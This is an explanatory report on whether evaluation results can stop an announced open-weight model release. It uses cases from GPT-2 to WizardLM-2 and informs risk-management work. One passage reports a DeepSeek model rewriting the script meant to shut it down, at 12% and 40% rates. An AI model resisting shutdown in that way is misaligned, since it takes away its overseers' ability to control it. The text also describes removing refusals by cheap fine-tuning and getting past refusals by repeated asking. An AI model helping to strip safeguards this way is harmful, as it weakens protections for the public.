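# Can evaluation findings still stop an open-weight AI release after its date is announced?

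## What it means to stop a release of model weights

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release, and they often announce the date before their safety tests have finished. Suppose a laboratory has promised to release a model's weights on Friday, and on Tuesday its testers report that the model can take over a simulated company network. By then customers have made plans and journalists have reported the date. The laboratory can publish on Friday anyway, publish later, publish a changed model, or keep the weights private. This report asks whether the test result can still affect that decision.

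The same result would be less pressing for a model that people only use online, because the laboratory could release it, watch how people used it, and switch it off if the testers turned out to be right. If the laboratory publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why publication is final

The developer of an open-weight model usually keeps the training data and training code, so the model is not fully open source, but the weights alone are enough to run it. Once the weights are public, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers post models and code, can take a model down, which puts off many casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy can post it somewhere else. Thinking Machines,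 an American company that publishes weights itself, also writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that "release is irreversible".

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

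Users can also remove safeguards once they have a copy of the model. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers, sit outside the model, and a user who runs a private copy can leave them off. Others are in the weights, chiefly training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Users can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. Fewer than 100 examples have been enough to defeat techniques meant to resist this, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance confirmed by outside attackers lasted several hundred training steps, and they note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

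Many people fine-tune open-weight models to remove their safeguards. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 such modified models on Hugging Face. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report hundreds of modified versions of gpt-oss.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because the model never learns the material and an attacker has less to bring back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked on one experiment with this method. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* puts filtering at more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, a model that knows nothing about a subject can still answer questions about it if a user pastes in a textbook. Filtering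 also has to happen before training, so a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model would have to filter the data and train again, which cannot be done in a few days.

The developer also loses the ability to oversee how the model is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to a host, which can monitor use, limit how much each customer does, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. None of these controls works on a copy that someone has downloaded. Many users want downloadable weights for this reason, because they can keep their data on their own machines and build on a model that no provider can change or retire. A developer cannot offer these benefits without the danger, since both come from its lack of control over downloaded copies.

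### The steps of access

A developer can stop at any of several arrangements between a model that only its makers use and one that anybody can download.

| Step | Who holds the weights | Can the developer still withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Yes |
| Hosted access, through an app or a programming interface | The developer or its hosting partners | Yes: it can close accounts, change the model or switch it off |
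| Hosted fine-tuning, where customers adapt the model on the developer's servers | The developer or its hosting partners | Yes, and this covers the adapted versions too |
| Weights for approved users | The developer and each recipient | In part: it can refuse new downloads and demand deletion, but it cannot make sure of deletion |
| Public weights | Anyone | No |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the loss of control at the last step, when the weights become public. Strictly, the developer begins to lose control one step earlier, when an approved laboratory has its own copy, because the developer then relies on a contract and on that laboratory's security. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer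 Z.AI, treat controlled download as a way to keep many benefits of openness without the full risk. That seems right while the recipients are few and careful, but less so as their number grows.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back, as Tse and colleagues point out. It therefore needs to learn about problems during the hosted steps in the table, when it can still act on them. Hosted fine-tuning is especially informative, because it shows the developer how people would adapt the weights while it can still shut down the service. Z.AI went through some of these steps with its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, wider hosted access followed, and the company published the weights after it had finished its safety evaluations.

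### What a test can report

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Zhang describes three methods: automated assessments, which give the model tasks and score its answers; expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from it; and human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Uplift trials need volunteers and supervision, so their results are probably the most likely to arrive late.

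An evaluation's result can take several forms, including a score, a comparison with other models and a finding about safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AISI published in July 2026, contains all three. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 on average. On a separate set of 70 shorter tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

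An evaluation score can stop a release only if someone has decided beforehand what score is too high. Many large developers have written policies under which a result above a threshold calls for stronger protection or rules out public release. Comparing a model with what is already available matters mostly to people who judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can each look acceptable and still build up to a large total over successive releases.

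Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, a bad result is stronger evidence of danger than a good result is of safety.

Results about safeguards need the most care because they mean different things for a hosted service and for released weights. In November 2026 Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it did so at a rate of 12% with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. The 12% rate is the relevant one for deciding whether to host the model, but anyone deciding whether to publish the weights should assume at least 40%, since the download doesn't include the filters.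 The 40% rate also describes the model only as its makers left it. A worst-case assessment also has to consider what the model does after malicious fine-tuning, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

This changes how much some findings matter. Suppose Tuesday's report had shown that a clever prompt gets round the model's refusals. A host would urgently patch the problem. The finding should matter little for a weight release, because the developer should have assumed from the start that users would remove the refusals. The model's underlying capability matters instead. Tse and colleagues conclude that the same level of capability can be tolerable in a hosted model but too high for published weights.

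DeepSeek adopted similar reasoning in a policy summary of December 3, 2026. The policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, and the company must test any model it plans to publish with the hosted service's protections turned off. A day later, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from the company's website.

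### Delay, modification, halt and withdrawal

People say that a developer "stopped" a release when they mean quite different things.

- **Delay:** the developer publishes the same weights later than it said.
- **Modification:** it publishes a changed model, on time or late.
- **Halt:** it never publishes that model's weights. It may go on hosting the model, or publish a smaller one.
- **Withdrawal:** it takes the weights down after publishing them. AISI's researchers think this can still slow the spread, especially if a safer replacement draws users away, but it does not reach the copies already made.

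Writers on the subject do not always distinguish a delay from a halt. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, a model that crosses a red line has its release "suspended or postponed" until a new evaluation, which could mean a two-week wait or a permanent one, and outsiders cannot tell which at first. An open-ended postponement is best counted as a delay while the developer says it still plans to publish, and as a halt once it says it does not. If the developer stops commenting, the release is best recorded as "unpublished as of" a given date.

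Modification is harder to judge, because whether it counts as a stop depends on whether it removes the capability the testers found. If the laboratory spends the rest of the week training the model to refuse network attacks and publishes on Friday, it has probably changed very little for an attacker who knows how to fine-tune. If it retrains the model so that the skill is gone and does not come back under fine-tuning, it has in effect stopped the release of the original weights and released a different model.

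### Kinds of announced date

The more precisely a developer announces a release date, the less room it has to delay. A developer that says "in the coming months" can take three weeks for another round of tests without anyone outside noticing. A named month leaves less room, and the end of a named month leaves less still. In its July post, for example, AISI noted that the weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were "announced for end of July". If the developer names a day, even a 24-hour delay is public. A countdown on a website leaves the least room, because it draws an audience that would be watching when the release failed to appear.

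Some developers promise a release once a condition is met, without giving a date. When Thinking Machines released its model Inkling in July 2026, it also previewed a smaller one, Inkling-Small, whose weights would follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Willison's *Inkling* (2026) quotes the wording as "once that work is complete". This sets no deadline, but it implies that the work will end in a release.

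If a developer gives only a vague release date, outsiders may not be able to tell that the release was delayed. A lack of recorded delays among such releases is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong in testing.

### Four questions for each case

The releases from 2019 to 2026 differ in almost everything, from the size of the model to the country of the developer. Four questions make them comparable:

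1. Was there a public date, and of what kind?
2. Was there a late finding, meaning a result that arrived after the announcement and before the weights were public?
3. Who had the power to stop the release?
4. What was the outcome: publication on time, delay, modification, halt or withdrawal?

An evaluation result can affect the release date if it arrives before the announcement, but after the weights are published it can lead only to a withdrawal. The developer's own management usually has the power to stop a release. Özcan and colleagues write that the decision "rests solely on the judgment" of developers, with no shared standards to guide it. Outside testers can give warnings and publish their findings, but they can't block a release. Zhang, writing in June 2026, found that government bodies had recognised restricting a release as one of the strongest safeguards available but still had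 no clear procedure for doing it.

Many cases will provide little evidence about whether findings can stop a release after its date is announced. When tests find no problems and the weights appear on schedule, nobody learns whether a bad result would have delayed them. A delay is not much more informative if the developer gives no reason or attributes it to server problems. The informative cases are those in which a serious finding arrived after the date was public, while someone still had the power to act on it.

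## GPT-2 in 2019: release in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and declined to publish its weights. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a short prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. Over the next nine months OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of weights (also called parameters), with the full model last.

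| Month in 2019 | Model OpenAI published | What OpenAI said about the next step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | No plan to publish a larger model; a public discussion of the strategy in six months |
| May | 355 million | It hoped research would give it the confidence to publish larger models |
| August | 774 million | Its "current plan" was to publish the full model "in a few months" |
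| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | None: this was the last step |

OpenAI's early posts count the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and older accounts use those labels.

### From refusal to staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses of the model that the laboratory feared: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. Human writers could already do all of this, so the worry was mainly that a text generator would make it cheap.

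OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI began to call the process a "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. In November OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", but the February announcement contained no plan to publish the full model. The new wording probably made it harder to withhold. A laboratory that has declined to publish a model can leave it unpublished, but once it describes each release as a step in a series, people expect the last step, and the laboratory has to explain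 itself if it stops short.

In May 2019, OpenAI began sharing the two larger models with selected partners. By August, four universities and institutes were studying the full model. Cornell University looked at how easily generated text fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect its output after fine-tuning. These partners had access to the full model for months before its public release.

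### What the tests found

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person had generated the GPT-2 samples and selected some of them, so the 72% applies to the model with a human editor. In August, OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

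Cornell then compared the model sizes by asking people to rate the credibility of each model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said these results made it more inclined to publish the full model, because the gain over the 774-million-parameter model seemed small.

That reading is reasonable as far as it goes. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, and the first doubling added 0.65 points while the second added only 0.19, so credibility seems to have been levelling off. But OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had published three months before. The gain over the 355-million-parameter model was 0.84 points. Because each stage becomes the baseline for the next, staged release makes it easier for small increases to add up, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about.

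The results on detection were worse. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and that existing methods were in the low to mid-90s. Accuracy must be this high because most text is written by people, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If a website carries a million human-written posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 10,000 false alarms. By November OpenAI had built its own detector by training an existing language model to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. It caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI judged this too low to rely on the detector alone and recommended combining it with human judgment and metadata (information about where a text came from).

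By the standard OpenAI had set out in August, detection was still not good enough, but OpenAI published the full model anyway. It also gave detection as a reason to publish. Larger models' text was harder to detect, but detectors trained on that text became more accurate, so researchers would benefit from having the model. The argument is sound, but it means poor detection could count for or against release, and OpenAI had not said beforehand which.

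The Middlebury researchers produced the most worrying result. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and showed that the models could then generate propaganda for each. Detectors did poorly on the output, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. OpenAI reported this in November, in the post announcing the full model's release, but did not explain why the result didn't justify withholding the model. One possible reason is that extremists could already fine-tune the public 774-million-parameter model. That would be a good reason if the full model wrote propaganda only slightly better, but OpenAI's summary doesn't compare the sizes on this task.

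OpenAI also watched for misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that by August OpenAI had found no malicious attempts and several useful applications, including code completion and grammar help. In November OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. This is weak reassurance, since OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

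### Whether any result would have stopped the next step

OpenAI gave no threshold for withholding a model in its public posts. For the May release, it listed the factors it had considered: how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human effort that took, how soon others might replicate and publish the models, what misuse it could see or infer, how much demand there was for good uses, and what experts advised. It didn't say how much each factor counted or what result would have kept the 355-million-parameter model private.

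The August post came closer to a stop condition. OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the largest model in "a few months", but that it was "plausible" that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model "could change this". It gave no more exact date, and did not say how serious the findings or misuse would have to be, or whether the plan would change to a delay, a modified model or a halt.

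Because OpenAI had not committed in August to a condition for stopping the release, it was free to decide in November which findings mattered. Two conditions that would both have seemed sensible in August would have led to opposite decisions. A rule to stop if the credibility gain over the 774-million-parameter model exceeded half a point would have allowed the release, while a rule to stop unless a detector reached 99.9% would have prevented it.

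The Middlebury and detector results are the closest this case comes to late findings, and neither changed the outcome. The announced date is hard to blame, since OpenAI could have waited until the spring and still roughly kept to "a few months". The wish to provide "a test case of a full staged release process", which OpenAI gave as its reason for continuing, may have mattered more. A laboratory with that aim has a reason to complete the series whatever the tests find, although stopping halfway because of a bad result would have taught other developers more.

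### A student announces a release and cancels it

Meanwhile, in early June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a replication of the largest GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It had taken about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of Leahy's own money, and a Google research programme had provided the heavy computing for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy promised to publish the weights on July 1 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

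This was a firmer date than any OpenAI gave, and it came with an explicit but loose condition that the release would go ahead unless objectors persuaded Leahy otherwise. Many people tried, and on June 13 Leahy cancelled the release in an essay, as the dated list of posts by Leahy (2019) shows. This was a halt by the definitions above, since Leahy set no new date.

The reasons had little to do with the model itself. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that borrows the title of Leahy's essay, quotes them at length. Leahy first spent an hour talking with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI and learned more about the dangers, but still was not convinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be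 in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. Leahy accepted this and wrote that delaying a release for further evaluation "should be the norm rather than the exception". Publishing over OpenAI's objections would have weakened that norm, even if OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2.

Leahy had announced the replication without evaluating it properly, assuming that the same hardware and similar code would give a similar model. With OpenAI's help, Leahy then compared the two models on three standard tests of text prediction, where a lower score is better. OpenAI's model scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. In the *Addendum* to the essay, Leahy judged the copy's text generation less dangerous than that of even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. This late result favored release, but Leahy still withheld the model, partly because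 someone might use it as a shortcut to train a better one and partly because releasing it would have undercut the argument about norms.

So the cancellation is evidence that an argument can stop an announced release, but hardly any evidence that a test result can. It was also an easy decision to make, because Leahy had no customers or investors to disappoint. Some commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that he lost nothing by withholding a model that did not work, and that doing so looked noble. The post's author replied that Leahy had given careful reasons and had not simply given way to the famous people at OpenAI.

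Announcing the date publicly did some good here. One commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing what amounted to an ultimatum. But Shlegeris, whose argument persuaded Leahy, confirmed that he would not have got in touch without the public announcement. An announced date can bring out objections that a developer would not otherwise hear, provided the developer has left time to listen and is willing to change the plan.

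### How a rival copy weakens the case for waiting

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported scores similar to OpenAI's on most of the text-prediction tests. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description of it.

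They argued that OpenAI's delay protected people only if the model was hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not. They also thought large language models were the best tools for recognising machine-written text, and that withholding them therefore hindered detection. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success, whereas OpenAI had approached Leahy almost at once.

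A copy matters because withholding a model is useful only if it prevents harm. It could prevent a great deal while nobody else has published anything comparable. Once an equally good copy is on the internet, malicious users can download that instead, so the marginal risk of releasing the original is close to zero. Withholding it still deprives researchers and honest users of the better-documented version.

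By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. If five groups each have a working copy, decide independently, and have only a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the least cautious one tends to decide for all of them. A developer that knows this may conclude that it might as well publish, even if no copy has been released yet.

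There are two reasons not to draw that conclusion too quickly. First, a claimed copy may not match the original. Leahy's used at least as much hardware as OpenAI's and performed far worse, yet for several days people argued about its release as though it were as good as the original. A developer should test a rival's announced copy before deciding that it no longer makes sense to wait. Second, the groups did not decide independently. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all withheld their own largest models in 2019, and the first two had explicitly adopted staged release from OpenAI. OpenAI's restraint probably made others less likely to publish, at least for a while.

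The staged release caused a short delay. A comparable copy of GPT-2 became public about six months after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI published the original nearly three months later.

### Precaution or publicity stunt

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to attract attention. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out the theory that journalists cover research more eagerly if it sounds dangerous, and that the coverage would make OpenAI's safety work look more valuable. The best evidence for this theory is that OpenAI gave a few journalists access to the full model before it published the research. The digital-rights group EFF complained that this produced headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Even Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had copied the staged approach, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

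Other critics said the policy would not work, without questioning OpenAI's motives. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that it would hurt students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop malicious users from building their own copy. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared generated text with Photoshopped images, which fool people only until they learn that photographs can be edited. If that is right, an early release offers some protection by teaching people to be sceptical.

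On the other side, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI told VentureBeat that they were not highly confident the model would do more good than harm. Caution under that much uncertainty is defensible even if the harm never comes. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published as the opposing view, answered the Photoshop comparison by saying that faking had never been so easy and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment".

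OpenAI's actions after February count against the theory that withholding the model was only a stunt. It gave outsiders the model and published results that were awkward for its own decision, including the propaganda finding and the weakness of its detector, which it didn't need to do for publicity. But OpenAI may well have wanted both safety and attention, as the journalists' early access suggests. Its motive also matters less than the critics' practical point. They argued that the model was too easy to reproduce for withholding it to achieve much beyond a few months' delay, and the Brown copy largely confirmed this.

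In hindsight, OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 look more accurate than its timing. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (April 2026) calls the company's worries about fake news, spam and impersonation "well-founded", given how much AI-generated junk is now online. But much larger models came in between, so this doesn't show that publishing GPT-2 did harm. Five years later, Clark, who had defended the policy in 2019, compared it to a financial bet, in which a trader can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

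*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release, though later developers have more often varied the kind of access between stages than the size of the model. It estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI allowed about three months between steps, which is long compared with later releases.

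## 2022 to 2024: leaks, a withheld model and a failed withdrawal

OpenAI could have kept the full GPT-2 private at any stage, because only OpenAI and a few trusted partners had the weights. In four cases between 2022 and 2024, other developers tried to hold weights back, limit who received them or take them down, and only one attempt worked. These cases help show whether a decision to stop a release actually keeps the weights from the public, although none is a clear example of a bad test result arriving after an announced date.

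### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a partner publishes first

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from written descriptions. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich led its development. Stability AI, a startup, supplied the computing power. In August 2022 the partners released the weights to researchers first and promised a public release "soon".

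That release came on August 22. In a letter archived by Vote Smart, US congresswoman Anna Eshoo called the release unsafe and urged two White House officials to act against similar ones, with export controls if necessary.

Users were soon asking for the next version, 1.5, but Stability gave no date. Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, listed several reasons for the wait in a question session that October, transcribed in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. He said the developers wanted more time because of "edge cases of danger". They were also still working out what the model had learned, having found that it could recognise artists who were not in its training data. Lawyers were helping to transfer control of the model from the Munich group to Stability, which Mostaque believed was nearly complete. He also mentioned Eshoo's letter.

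Runway did not wait to release *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022), whose file history on Hugging Face begins on October 20. Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, according to a notice by the staff member julien-c in *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied in the same thread that there had been no breach and that the model continued research Runway had helped to create, and thanked Stability for the "compute donation". Stability then withdrew its request. One commenter argued that Stability never had a case, because 1.5 was made by further training earlier models whose licence let anyone distribute modified copies, but no court tested that argument.

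Stability's caution had no effect because Runway also had the weights and believed it was entitled to publish them. Even without Runway, Stability's management could not have been sure of enforcing a halt. Mostaque told the same audience that nearly all the company's developers had contracts allowing them to release any model they worked on, and added, "So legally, we can't stop them." He offered this as a guarantee that Stability would stay open. Brooks (2023), testifying to the US Senate for Stability, said that the company "took over the exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion in 2022. If so, it gained that control too late to hold back 1.5.

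Waiting might not have prevented much harm, because version 1.5 probably added little risk. Mostaque said it was only a small improvement on version 1.4, which anyone could already download. The most serious finding came 14 months later, in December 2023, and concerned the training data. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* that Stanford researchers had found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION, the index of 5.8 billion images used to train models such as Stable Diffusion. The researchers also called an older version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Stability said it had not released that version.

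Google had found a similar problem before releasing its own image generator, Imagen, which was built on a LAION dataset. An audit of the dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google decided in 2022 not to make Imagen public. The audit could still prevent a release because Google had sole control of the weights.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already public, so withdrawal was the only option left. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero, "We can't take that back," because many people already had the model on their own machines. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, 22 months after publishing it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained models, although David Evan Harris,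 a Berkeley researcher, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available.

The removal achieved little. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by a child-safety organisation, found no sign that GitHub or the model-sharing site Civitai had also removed the model. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, explains that a user posted an "archival re-upload" on Hugging Face itself. The original file was also no longer the main problem. Thorn reports that offenders mostly used versions of 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult sexual material. Thorn therefore thinks that even careful filtering by the original developers would have had a limited effect, though it still considers filtering essential.

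### LLaMA: approved researchers only

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It tried to avoid a public release by offering the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, which is the fourth step in the table of access above.

The arrangement lasted about a week. On Friday, March 3, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through torrents, which let users download a file from one another with no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that someone asked Meta, on its GitHub page, to add a torrent link. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quoted a user who had the smallest model running by March 4 in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a high-end gaming card could provide.

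Meta could have stopped approving researchers that weekend, but that would have inconvenienced only those who had not yet applied. In June, Senator Josh Hawley (2023) and a colleague wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about LLaMA's "unrestrained availability". They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model and what the company had done to prevent abuse. It was too late for the answers to change this release, though Meta could use them to change its next one.

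OpenAI's partners studied the full GPT-2 for months before its release without a known leak, so sharing weights with outsiders does not always lead to one. The risk depends heavily on the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights. With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. With 500, it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. The 0.5% is invented, and real recipients differ in how careful they are, but even a developer that screens each applicant well can make a leak nearly certain by approving enough of them.

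Demand also affects the risk of a leak. An obscure research model may interest only a small group of specialists. Thousands of people wanted LLaMA, and any one recipient could supply them all by leaking the weights. An earlier leak had given some warning of this. Mostaque said in the October session that someone had leaked Stable Diffusion's weights during the stage meant for academics.

A developer should therefore assume that weights distributed widely to approved researchers will probably become public. It should finish any test that could rule out publishing the weights before it approves the first large batch of researchers. Hosted access would have let the researchers Meta approved examine the model's behaviour without risking a leak, although it would have been less useful to those who wanted to study or modify the weights.

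### Llama 2 34B: one size stays behind

Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, in July 2023, and this time let almost anyone who accepted its licence download the weights. It had trained models with roughly 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, but it held back the 34-billion model. Meta wrote in its paper that it was delaying it "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team".

The paper nevertheless includes safety results for all four sizes of the chat version. On an automated test for toxic text, every size produced effectively none. Meta also had people judge the models' answers to about 2,000 prompts meant to draw out unsafe replies. The 34-billion-parameter model broke the safety guidelines more often than the other three, but the paper doesn't connect this result to the delay. The testers may have seen the higher rate and wanted time to investigate, or the model may have been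 last in line for testing. Since Meta gave only the second kind of reason, the case is better evidence that a missing test can hold back a model than that a bad result can.

Meta described this as a delay, but it still hadn't released the 34-billion-parameter chat model when it moved on to Llama 3 in April 2024, and it never did. In practice the delay became a halt, which Meta apparently never had to announce.

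Withholding one model from a family is much less disruptive than cancelling a launch. When Meta held back its 34-billion-parameter model, it kept its launch date, its publicity and its partners' plans, and customers could use the 13-billion or 70-billion model instead. Meta also disclosed the missing size when it announced the family, so it had made no earlier promise to release that model. A company that has announced a date for a single model doesn't have this option, because without that model it has nothing to launch.

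However, the halt was easy for Meta partly because it protected people from so little. Anyone seeking to misuse a Llama 2 model could download the more capable 70-billion version and train away its refusals. Withholding the 34-billion model mainly spared ordinary users a chat model that might have behaved worse than the other sizes. Meta did not treat the underlying weights as dangerous either. In August 2023 it published Code Llama, a set of programming models built by training Llama 2 further, including a 34-billion one. Dropping one size would be a serious safety measure if it were the largest, which is usually the most capable and the one that attracts customers, but Meta did not have to decide whether to do that.

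### WizardLM-2: the test that came after the release

In April 2024 a group of researchers at Microsoft published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models they had made by fine-tuning models from the French company Mistral. About a day later the weights disappeared from the group's pages. The researchers apologised and said they had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which Microsoft required before any release. They said they would finish the test and republish the models as soon as possible.

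By then other people had downloaded the weights and begun posting copies, which the licence allowed. The copies stayed online, and the official version did not return that year. The announcement that Microsoft had removed the model probably encouraged some people to save it.

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft had decided in advance that a model must undergo a particular test before release. But the researchers could evidently upload the weights without anyone confirming that the test had been done. If Microsoft had required a second person to check for the test result before unlocking the upload, the same oversight would have delayed the release by a day or two.

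Microsoft's researchers reported that they had not tested the models for toxicity. They did not report finding anything dangerous, though the episode is sometimes told that way. The models probably added only modest risk in any case, since Mistral had already published the models they were built on. A worrying toxicity score would have come too late to matter much, and a good one would mainly have allowed Microsoft to restore the official copy.

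### The last point at which stopping works

Each of these developers could have kept its weights private at some point, but in three cases it was too late to do so by the time the developer tried to limit the damage.

| Model | Who had the weights when the developer tried to stop or limit their spread | Last point at which a stop was likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stability and Runway | Before both partners had the weights without an agreed rule on release |
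| LLaMA | Meta and its approved researchers, then anyone | Before Meta approved researchers in large numbers |
| Llama 2 34B | Meta | Still open when Meta held the model back |
| WizardLM-2 | Anyone who had downloaded it | Before the upload |

The deadline for test results is therefore often earlier than the official release. A developer can no longer stop a release once someone outside its control has a copy and is free, or careless enough, to publish it. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this happened before there was a release date. Even if Stability had received an alarming test result on October 19, the model could still have appeared on the 20th unless Stability had persuaded Runway to wait.

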